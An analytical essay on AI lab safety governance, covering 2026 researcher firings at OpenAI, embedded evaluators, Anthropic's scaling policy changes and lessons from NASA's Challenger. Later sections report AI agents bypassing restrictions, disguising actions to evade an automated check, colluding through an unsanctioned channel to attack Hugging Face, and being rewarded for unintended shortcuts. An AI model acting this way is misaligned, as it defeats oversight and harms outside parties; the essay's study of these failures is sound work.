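OpenAI had fired safety researchers for alleged leaking before. In April 2024, Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* relayed a report by The Information that the company had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov after an internal investigation. The report did not specify what they were accused of leaking.

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said he had sent three outside researchers a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures AGI would require. He wanted their feedback and had removed what he considered sensitive. He said OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028, and that it also held against him a memo about its weak security that he had shared with board members. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal.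 Mowshowitz finds Aschenbrenner's account credible.

In the second dispute, OpenAI confirmed on 1 October 2026 that it had fired Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, cited people familiar with the matter who said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said only that they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures".

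Their own accounts differ from one another as well as from OpenAI's:

- **Korbak** was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during its investigation of the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face, a software company, in July 2026. He says OpenAI told him that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done or when. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he gives his own explanation, which is that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.
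- **Balesni** says OpenAI told him that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He had worked with people at other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable. According to the three researchers' letter, as Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports, he removed sensitive details from material before he shared it.
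- **Wang** says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), she explains that she once had access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it. The letter adds that she opened a sensitive message by accident and told an executive.

All three researchers say that board members and top executives knew of their outside contacts, and they deny leaking the information about architectures that are harder to monitor. In an NPR report carried by KJZZ, OpenAI said that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes a longer statement in which the company mentions a breach beyond anything in the letter but doesn't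 describe it. METR declined to comment.

Aschenbrenner could name a document and say who received it, but neither side has publicly identified anything that someone improperly shared in the case of the 2026 firings. OpenAI may have good legal reasons for silence, and a company can reasonably dismiss someone who reads an executive's mail or passes on trade secrets. But outsiders can't tell from the public evidence whether OpenAI was right to fire them.

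Colleagues will react to what they think happened, though. If a company says it fired someone for sending out a particular document, other employees learn not to send such documents. If it says only that the person broke its trust, a cautious employee will avoid anything that resembles what the person did, including conversations the company would have allowed. The three researchers asked OpenAI to spell out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI replied that it agreed with the letter's recommendations and that many of its researchers already work with such organisations.

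### What formal access has added

Formal access lets an outsider see material that a friend at the lab could lose their job for sharing. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes how the two labs tested each other's public models in early summer 2025. Each lab used its in-house tests for misaligned behaviour, such as flattering users, resisting being switched off or helping with misuse. They relaxed some of the safeguards around the models so that the results would reflect the models themselves.

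Each company learned about both its rival's models and its own. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* summarises the results. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were on the whole at least as well aligned as its own. It had more concerns about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, mainly over misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but less good at resisting users who tried to trick them into breaking rules. The Claude 4 models did especially well on some tests for scheming and especially badly on others.

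The exercise was more useful than a friendly conversation because both companies had to publish something that the other could check. But it covered only public models, so outsiders learned nothing from it about unreleased systems, and both companies had released newer models by the time the results came out.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack went further because METR and Redwood Research could examine OpenAI's internal records. Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, first had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

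OpenAI had already announced in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, but Korbak credits the outside investigators with revealing the scale of the break-in. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, the public knew after the August reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had found an unsanctioned channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them took part in the attack. The scale matters because a fix for one badly behaved agent may not work against hundreds that share information.

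The investigators had far too little time to read everything. If all three had done nothing but read for six eight-hour days, each would have had about seven seconds per message or file. They therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, though they acknowledged in their report that these agents have much worse judgement than human researchers. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". More days on site would have helped, but someone also has to find better ways to review what large groups of agents do.

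The investigation also relied on informal trust. An outsider visiting for two days doesn't know which records exist and needs someone like Korbak to point to the right ones. If his account of his dismissal is accurate, the next employee in that position will be more careful about what to volunteer, and the next outside team may learn less in the same time.

### The pledges to embed evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with about the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. Later that month several labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House in which they agreed to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

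Anthropic chose Accenture, a large consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's evaluators are supposed to be able to watch training, speak with staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models, which would give them a view much closer to an employee's. But Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. As Tom's Guide notes, a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

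OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms, which differ a good deal between the four:

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
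| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run that uses reinforcement learning | Sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

This falls short of the access Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI responds that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessment, that it expects to deepen these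 relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

The rules on conversations matter most for contact. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. So an employee with worrying information that the leadership doesn't want to discuss can't take it to the assessors privately, even though they work in the same building. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This limit on publishing is defensible, because employees can be wrong and Apollo may say publicly when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. The limits on who Apollo can talk to are harder to defend as a way of finding the truth, though they do help OpenAI protect its secrets.

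The agreements protect the assessors' independence in some ways. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing, equipment and workspace but does not otherwise pay it. Transluce will report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Readers of these reports should at least be able to see where the gaps are, which they can't do with most company announcements.

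Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but thinks they leave out a central job of an embedded evaluator, because none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Nobody can judge the pilots by their results yet. Transluce planned to start its six-week pilot in early December, which means it runs into January 2027, and hopes to do a broader assessment afterward. Its full findings, including those about internal-only models, will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee may learn things about OpenAI's models that most of the company's staff don't know.

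## Whether outside ideas become plans inside a lab

A board committee that learns of a dangerous internal model still has to decide what to do about it, perhaps within days. Suppose a safeguard takes 18 months to design, build and test, and a company gets three months' warning that it will need it. The company will have the safeguard in time only if somebody started work at least 15 months before the warning. Lab staff with products to ship have little reason to start that early, but someone at a nonprofit can spend a year on a problem no lab has yet. They may prepare for the wrong problem or design something no company will use.

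### Ten employees in a careless company

The careless lab that Shlegeris imagines in his 2025 essay *Ten people on the inside* is a hard test for such preparation. Like many startups, the company lets people go ahead with what they want to do, so its ten concerned employees have some freedom. But they have very little political capital, so the best they can do is make it easier for the company to leave them alone than to fire them.

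Any safety measure the ten introduce has to use little computing power, because they control only a small share of the company's total. It also can't make their colleagues' work harder, because the company will undo it if it does. The measure can be as complicated as they like if only their own team has to deal with the complexity.

Shlegeris still thinks that ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk. He finds the scenario "scarily plausible" and worries that too much safety planning assumes a responsible company with a comfortable lead. He also expects there to be many more concerned people outside the company than the ten inside, so he wants outsiders to do research that the ten can use, and to start now on techniques that work on a low budget.

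What the outsiders should prepare depends on how close the competing companies are and how careful each one is. If one careless company is far ahead, a more responsible company behind it might do more good by producing research the leader can adopt than by reducing the risk from its own models. If several companies are about level and only some are careless, the ten should focus on stopping their own company from causing a catastrophe, while people elsewhere can do the research that benefits everyone.

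One commenter thought a careless company might stop the ten from doing or publishing research that demonstrates danger, but might also distrust the same research from outsiders. Another thought the company could conclude that people who worry about misalignment cause trouble, and stop hiring them.

### How much the ten could do

Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten safety staff with 3% of the company's computing power, after a commenter persuaded him to go that high. That commenter started from headcount, since ten people out of about 1,000 researchers is 1%, then raised the figure because some of the work would be obviously reasonable and useful to the company for reasons besides safety. A second commenter also started from 1% but lowered it to about 0.3%, arguing that safety staff don't need unusual amounts of computing and that the company presumably values their work less than what its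 other researchers do, or those researchers would be doing it already. At a company with 100,000 AI chips, the ten would get 3,000 chips on the high estimate and 300 on the low one.

The second commenter didn't think this disagreement mattered much, because 0.3% is enough for useful safety work. They cared more about who the ten were, since a carefully chosen group might achieve something but ten random safety researchers probably wouldn't. Another participant agreed that some of the ten would need more hustle and political savvy than most safety people have.

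The same commenter mainly objected to the idea of a measure that burdens nobody. They thought there were "approximately zero useful things" of this kind, because large companies run complicated systems under many constraints. Even asking a colleague for information takes up the colleague's time. Someone who agreed said the usual attitude is to treat a system that barely works as finished, so any change must bring a benefit worth the risk of breaking it.

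The reply was that the objector was generalising from Google, whose products are unusually complicated, whereas the ten would mostly deal with AI systems the company uses internally. The objector conceded that colleagues might tolerate checks that run after the work is done, especially if the company also found the results useful. This seems more promising than trying to be invisible. If every useful measure takes somebody some effort, outsiders should prefer research that gives that person something in return.

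OpenAI's record suggests that the low estimate of computing power is closer to the truth. In July 2023 the company set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a safety researcher. The team had four years to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power. That month Fortune, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, reported that the team had never received close to 20% and that the leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

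The promise also covered only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, not a fifth of what it would acquire later. If a company's computing power triples every year, a fifth of today's total is about 0.7% of the total three years later. A commenter on Shlegeris's essay suspected that 3% of a lab's computing power would be more than OpenAI had promised. The Superalignment team had a public pledge and was led by a chief scientist, so ten employees with neither might not get even 1%.

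### How the safety policy reached Anthropic

The frontier safety policy got much further than the Superalignment promise. Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, as METR was then called, worked out the framework in 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who didn't yet work at a lab, helped develop it and wrote in *We're Not Ready* that he had spent much of the previous few months trying to get companies to adopt such policies. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similar, between 10% and 90% if advanced AI came relatively soon.

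METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explains that under such a policy, a company states in advance which dangerous abilities its current safeguards couldn't handle, and tests its models for them. If a model has such an ability before better safeguards are ready, the company stops making its models more capable until they are. For example, if a model could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon, the company would need a reliable way to block such help, and security strong enough to stop anyone from stealing the model. METR, then called ARC Evals, hoped this would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry, since both could agree to base the decision on test results.

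Anthropic adopted its policy on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals published that explanation. Anthropic (2023) credits Christiano and ARC Evals with the framework and thanks ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its models at ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 safeguards if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its safeguards fell short of what a model required.

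The acknowledgement is good evidence that outsiders shaped the policy. It's weaker evidence that Anthropic would have had no such policy without them, since its founders were already worried about AI risk and might have written something similar. Christiano and Karnofsky also had easy access to Dario Amodei as his former housemates, though that doesn't show that the friendship played a part.

In its announcement, Anthropic hoped that other labs would follow, starting a "race to the top" in which competition would push companies to solve safety problems. OpenAI published a broadly similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) takes credit for encouraging both, and says that these voluntary policies helped inform laws in California, New York and the European Union that require developers to publish their own frameworks. ARC Evals had wanted the policies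 to serve as practice for regulation. From what Karnofsky has seen of policy discussions, officials care enormously about whether a safety measure would slow the industry down, so they find it much easier to require something that companies already do. An outside idea may therefore need a lab to adopt it before it can become law.

### What changed inside the company

Karnofsky began advising Anthropic on its Responsible Scaling Policy about a year after it came out, and joined the company full-time in January 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he counts it as a clear success that Anthropic's models now strongly resist jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules) when someone wants help with chemical or biological weapons. He believes the company wouldn't have achieved this without something very much like the policy. Researchers prioritized the necessary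 filters largely because the policy required them, and Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, 20 months after first writing them down. This is close to the planning benefit that people worried about AI risk hope for.

Karnofsky has reasons to view the policy favorably, since he helped invent it, works for Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. But his account of its results isn't entirely favorable. He isn't sure the work on jailbreaks was worth all the effort, and he calls the effect on information security mixed, partly because staff were confused about what the ASL-3 security standard meant.

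His account supports the objection that useful safety measures always burden someone. Engineers had to build the filters into Anthropic's products and keep them running cheaply. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, decide whom to exempt, and make sure partner companies offering Claude applied the same rules. Many of these people were busy and had their own views about what was dangerous. A senior employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, coordinated the work across departments. People cooperated because the leadership had made the goal official, but Shlegeris's ten employees would have no such authority.

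Anthropic also had to write a report explaining why it thought it met the ASL-3 standard. Since then, when someone has wanted to loosen a filter, colleagues have often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next report. Karnofsky likes this because it discourages risky changes without forbidding them.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy, which no longer contains the general promise to pause. The company gave several reasons. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but the results were ambiguous. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But those results don't show that the risk is high, and a long laboratory trial didn't settle the question either. Governments had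 also done less than Anthropic had hoped. And one company might not be able to achieve the safeguards it had in mind for later models. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that no one can currently secure a model against the most capable state attackers.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues mainly that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research on leading models. Futurism reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently voiced similar doubts, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

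Karnofsky adds that the pledge was about to matter because Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next set of thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required security by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the business so much that it amounted to a pause, and he thought either would be a bad idea for Anthropic. He also thought the pledge was distorting the company's risk assessments, because finding that a model had crossed a threshold would have had drastic consequences.

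Anthropic now separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls non-binding, and a report every three to six months on the risks from its models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company didn't lower any of its existing safeguards. Anthropic also still promises to delay in two situations:

- It has a significant lead. Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses the lead.
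- Its competitors are careful. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that the risk is contained. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless rival, which is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for. The company also admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either promise applies.

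### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by labs worthless. Karnofsky replies that a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals for these policies. He wanted them to push companies to work harder on safeguards, give regulators something to build on and create more agreement about the risks. He points out that ARC Evals had suggested an escape clause from the start, which would let a company keep going if its rivals' work was too dangerous and it had run out of other ways to stop them. The company would have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

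Anthropic described the pledge in much stronger terms. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, the company called its commitment to pause perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before 3.0, still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. One critic says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. Karnofsky concedes that the original policy gave too strong an impression of a unilateral commitment, and wishes it hadn't.

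A footnote to the 2023 policy said that another company's model posing a catastrophic risk doesn't make it acceptable for Anthropic's to do so. Version 3.0 allows Anthropic to justify going ahead partly on the grounds that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. The critics have the better case about what Anthropic promised. It is harder to say whether keeping the promise would have made anyone safer. Karnofsky argues that a lone pause would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit.

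The dispute also concerns whether Anthropic's governance can hold it to its commitments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors. The trust can't veto changes. It must approve any decision to proceed that relies heavily on the danger from other companies' models, but the board could remove that requirement by changing the policy. Critics also complain that Anthropic's agreement with its investors isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the directors the trust appoints could dismiss the chief executive.

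One critic wrote that a company hasn't committed to pause if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Anthropic had already changed smaller commitments. In 2023 it promised to define its ASL-4 tests before training a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards. It left this promise out of the October 2024 version of its policy and acknowledged the change only in the notes to the next version, more than five months later. In May 2025, about a week before it released the first model with ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the kinds of insider those safeguards had to stop.

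Almost any organisation can rewrite its own rules, so the practical question is how strongly it is deterred from doing so. Anthropic has to publish each new version, and version 3.0 drew a good deal of public anger, but the company evidently preferred that to the prospect of a long pause. The law may not add much pressure. As another critic noted, California and New York require a developer to follow its own safety framework, which means there is less to enforce if the company promises less in it.

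Anthropic now requires an outside review if a risk report covers a model powerful enough to meet its two-years-in-one test and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or a family member, romantic partner or housemate who works there. In the Bay Area this will exclude some of the people who know most about the subject, but it makes the remaining reviewers easier to trust.

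Chris Painter, METR's director, helped ARC Evals present the original idea in 2023. In Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, he praises the new risk reports but worries that a more flexible policy could have a "frog-boiling" effect, where a company persuades itself to accept a little more danger each time. ARC Evals had predicted from the beginning that voluntary commitments wouldn't be enough, so the loss of the pledge didn't refute its plan, but it left the plan dependent on governments to require what companies wouldn't do voluntarily.

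These policies also took effort that could have gone elsewhere. One critic estimated that about 60% of the AI safety field's talent and funding moved into testing models and developing conditional commitments, and he would have preferred a campaign for direct limits on AI development. Others thought he overstated the shift, and someone who recruits for METR said that few of its staff had previously worked full-time on technical safety. Karnofsky answered that he had seen roughly no political appetite for immediate limits. If Karnofsky is right, the field gave up less by pursuing these policies than the critic thinks.

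People outside the labs had also thought about how a careful company could avoid pausing alone. *Coordinated Pausing*, written while ARC Evals was developing its framework, examines how developers could pause together if one of them discovered a sufficiently dangerous model. A lab can adopt a testing policy by itself in a few months, but a joint pause requires its rivals to agree, so preparing the idea well does little to get it adopted.

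### What nuclear strategists had that labs lack

Outside ideas have helped to restrain rival powers before. The political scientist Emanuel Adler traced one example in his 1992 article *The Emergence of Cooperation*. Around 1960 a small community of American strategists and scientists, many of them at universities or at RAND, developed a new aim for arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union would try to ensure that neither could gain by striking first, instead of trying to abolish nuclear weapons. Surprisingly, this meant that missile defences could be dangerous, because a country that felt protected might be more willing to attack, and its rival would build more missiles to get through.

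Members of this community advised the Kennedy administration or took jobs in it, much as Karnofsky later joined Anthropic. They also discussed their ideas with Soviet scientists at international meetings, but persuading the Soviet government took years. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences would fuel the arms race, and Kosygin dismissed the argument. Five years later the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited such defences.

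Adler stresses that no two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, so leaders had to rely on theories about how one might start. AI companies also have to plan for a catastrophe that nobody has seen. But he chose a case in which the ideas succeeded, so we can't learn from it how many other well-prepared ideas governments ignored. The Cuban missile crisis had also badly frightened the United States and the Soviet Union in 1962.

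The strategists had several other advantages over someone with a plan for an AI lab. They were advising a government that controlled its country's whole arsenal and had one main rival to negotiate with. A lab's leaders control only one company, and several others may be close behind. Everyone also agreed that a hydrogen bomb could destroy a city, while Anthropic says it can't show convincingly whether its own models have become dangerous. The two superpowers could check on each other by satellite, and the treaty forbade them to obstruct this. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic, by contrast, finds it very hard to know what safeguards its competitors have, or even how capable their unreleased models are.

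The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, but it had to give six months' notice, which gave the other side time to respond. By contrast, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect the day the company announced it.

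## How companies react when a model behaves badly

A safety policy is of little use if staff see a model do something alarming and treat it as a glitch. Suppose an AI agent gets onto the internet during a test that should have kept it offline. An engineer who sees this as a bug would close the gap and restart the test. One who sees it as a warning would also ask why the agent looked for a way out, what else it has done, and whether anyone should keep running the model before they know. Supporters of contact hope that more staff will react the second way because they have already thought about what such a sign might mean, which is easier to do before a launch date depends on the answer.

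### How people get used to warning signs

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how capable people come to accept signs of danger. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she examined why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 after years of trouble with its booster rockets. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven people on board died.

Pairs of rubber rings sealed the joints in the boosters. Engineers had assumed that hot gas wouldn't damage these rings, but after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they found that it had eroded one. Vaughan shows that NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, went through the same sequence again and again:

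1. Engineers found a sign of danger.
2. They officially acknowledged that the risk was higher than they had thought.
3. They reviewed the evidence.
4. They concluded that the risk was acceptable.
5. The shuttle flew again.

Each time a shuttle returned safely, engineers found it easier to accept the damage the next time. They came to expect damage that would once have shocked them, and worried only when it got worse. In 1985 gas burned through one ring and began to erode its backup, but the flights continued. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

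On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA to wait for warmer weather because the rubber O-rings might seal too slowly in the cold. NASA's managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. The discussion had concentrated on flights with O-ring damage, which showed no clear link to temperature. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage and found that three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had O-ring damage, compared with all four of the colder ones.

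Vaughan thinks the managers mostly followed the rules, rather than knowingly breaking them to stay on schedule, and that many of the warnings looked weak or ambiguous until the accident made them look obvious. This is a problem for anyone who relies on contact to make companies careful, because NASA launched even though worried engineers took part in the decision and said the danger was real.

Contact with outsiders might help lab employees notice that they have become too relaxed about models escaping. An outsider who hasn't seen many harmless escapes may still find a new one alarming, but one who visits the lab every week may get used to them too.

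### What reliable organisations do differently

Some organisations run dangerous systems for years with very few serious accidents. Researchers call them high-reliability organisations, and the usual examples are nuclear power stations, air traffic control and nuclear aircraft carriers. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe describe these organisations' habits in *Managing the Unexpected*. Staff pay close attention to small failures and distrust simple explanations of them. They watch what is actually happening instead of assuming it matches the plan. They practise recovering from surprises, and in an emergency the person who knows most about the problem makes the decision, whatever their rank.

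Such an organisation treats a near miss as evidence that something is wrong, but the shuttle engineers came to treat it as a sign that the system could cope. Before NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, its managers made a similar mistake by playing down damage to the shuttle as a maintenance issue.

One writer on AI safety applies this research to a common plan for building advanced AI, in which a lab uses its current models to help make the next, more capable ones safe, and stops whenever the next step looks too dangerous. The writer argues this can work only if everyone with power over the project, including the leading engineers, sees being ready to stop as one of their main duties. People at the labs agreed that the organisation mattered, but seemed to put it in their top seven priorities, while the writer thinks it has to be in the top three.

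Pausing is hard. Researchers need something to do during a pause, and if managers let them choose, they may carry on making models more capable. People who disagree with the pause can take their knowledge to a rival. A manager who hasn't planned for these problems will be tempted to put off discussing a pause. Changing a culture also takes a long time. A group of hospitals in Iowa reported lowering its rate of serious safety events over about eight years, and hospital staff have the advantage of usually being able to see whom their mistakes have harmed.

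People who know about a danger aren't always careful, either. In a discussion of the writer's argument, someone described a high-security virus laboratory where his wife had worked. Staff had advanced degrees and about a month of safety training, but they still put off replacing the filters in their protective suits. He thought they had become overconfident because nothing bad had happened. This is a single second-hand account, but it fits what Vaughan found at NASA.

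Another participant predicted that companies with strong safety cultures will usually turn out to be strictly regulated. If that's right, concerned people may do more for lab culture by talking to officials than to engineers. Someone else thought that labs are more like companies that design computer chips or self-driving cars than like power stations, because labs keep building new things. Those companies often have a separate testing team, sometimes larger than the design team, whose job is to find as many serious faults as possible. This seems more dependable than trying to make everyone worried, since testers have a professional reason to look for faults even if their colleagues have stopped noticing them.

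### Whether a company would withdraw the model

Even if staff recognise a warning, the company may keep using the model. Shlegeris argued in 2024 that this could happen even after a developer caught its model trying to escape, and he returns to the point in Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*. Carrying on could sometimes be justified, because a responsible company might accept the danger from its own model if using it greatly reduced the danger from other people's models. But a company might also carry on without a good reason. Shlegeris thinks it plausible that the company would at least put a much larger share of its resources into the problem.

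He and his colleagues also suggest the least a reasonable company would do if one of its models, in normal use, seriously tried to escape or sabotage research. The company would tell the public and halt almost all use of any model about as capable or more capable. It would resume only if safety experts with no conflict of interest thought that resuming was the company's best way to reduce risk. Shlegeris guesses that real companies would do less.

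### How to tell whether contact made a difference

A company whose AI agents have just broken into another business has plenty of reasons to pause, even if nobody there has ever met someone worried about large-scale AI risk. Contact with worried people deserves credit for the company's response only if their input reached the decision-makers and made them act sooner or more firmly.

The timing of a reaction can help. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that contact has made a particular lab quicker to react. Suppose also that a lab pauses after a public disaster 90% of the time if contact has had this effect, and 80% of the time if it hasn't. After seeing such a pause, the person should raise their estimate only to

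$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.8}\approx 53\%.$$

Suppose that a lab stops over a private warning, before any known harm or press coverage, 30% of the time if contact has had the effect and 10% of the time if it hasn't. If the lab stops, an estimate of 50% that contact has had the effect should rise to $0.3/(0.3+0.1)=75\%$. If the lab ignores the warning, the estimate should fall to $0.7/(0.7+0.9)\approx44\%$. These numbers are invented, but they show why a quiet early reaction can be much stronger evidence than a pause after a scandal.

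A company may also pause because its own rules require it to. If concerned people helped write those rules years earlier, as they did with frontier safety policies, then contact contributed to the decision, even if nobody mentioned it when the company paused.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) described trouble with a model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round. In one test, it was supposed to post its results only on OpenAI's internal Slack, although the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post them on a public website. The model spent an hour getting past the restrictions and posted the results publicly. In another case, it disguised what it was doing to get past an automatic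 check, and its reasoning showed that this was deliberate.

OpenAI paused some staff's monitored access to the model because of such incidents. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that checks a whole series of actions, since each one can look harmless alone. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

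In this case, staff did ask what the model's behaviour meant, and apparently no public pressure forced them to. But OpenAI doesn't say who noticed the behaviour, how long staff took to stop the model or who argued for stopping it. It credits its practice of introducing models gradually and watching what happens, a practice that also makes commercial sense. Nothing in its account suggests that a concerned outsider had any influence. Because only staff had access to the model, pausing it was probably also cheaper than withdrawing a product.

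### Eight weeks of missed warnings

On the day it published that account, OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Staff had been seeing signs of trouble since May. The main dates appear in the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent exchanging messages through an unapproved channel, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI did not stop the agents from communicating |
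| 27 June | A security alert, which they traced to agents taking a test of hacking ability | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken control of an internal service | Staff took the service offline, made fixes and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Suspicious activity inside OpenAI's systems | OpenAI linked it to the attack and began containment on 20 July, then told the public on 21 July |

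About eight weeks passed between the first of these observations and containment. In early July, staff closed the gaps they had found and told the maker of the affected software about the flaw, as good security engineers should. But they restarted the tests two days after the alert, and the next day agents reached the internet again by another route.

Fixing the software couldn't change what the agents had already learned. Some of them had been trained while the message channel and internet access were available. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that OpenAI later found it had sometimes rewarded models during training for getting results by unintended methods. For example, one agent copied the answer to its task from a place it shouldn't have been able to reach and was rewarded for success. OpenAI might have discovered these rewards earlier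 if it had investigated why the agents kept looking for ways out.

The on-call staff deserve some leniency because they were watching a test in which the agents were supposed to find security flaws, so some suspicious activity was normal. OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for incidents didn't know about the message channel or understand its significance in early July. Information hadn't reached the people who needed it, a problem Vaughan also found at NASA. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signs could have led it to respond sooner.

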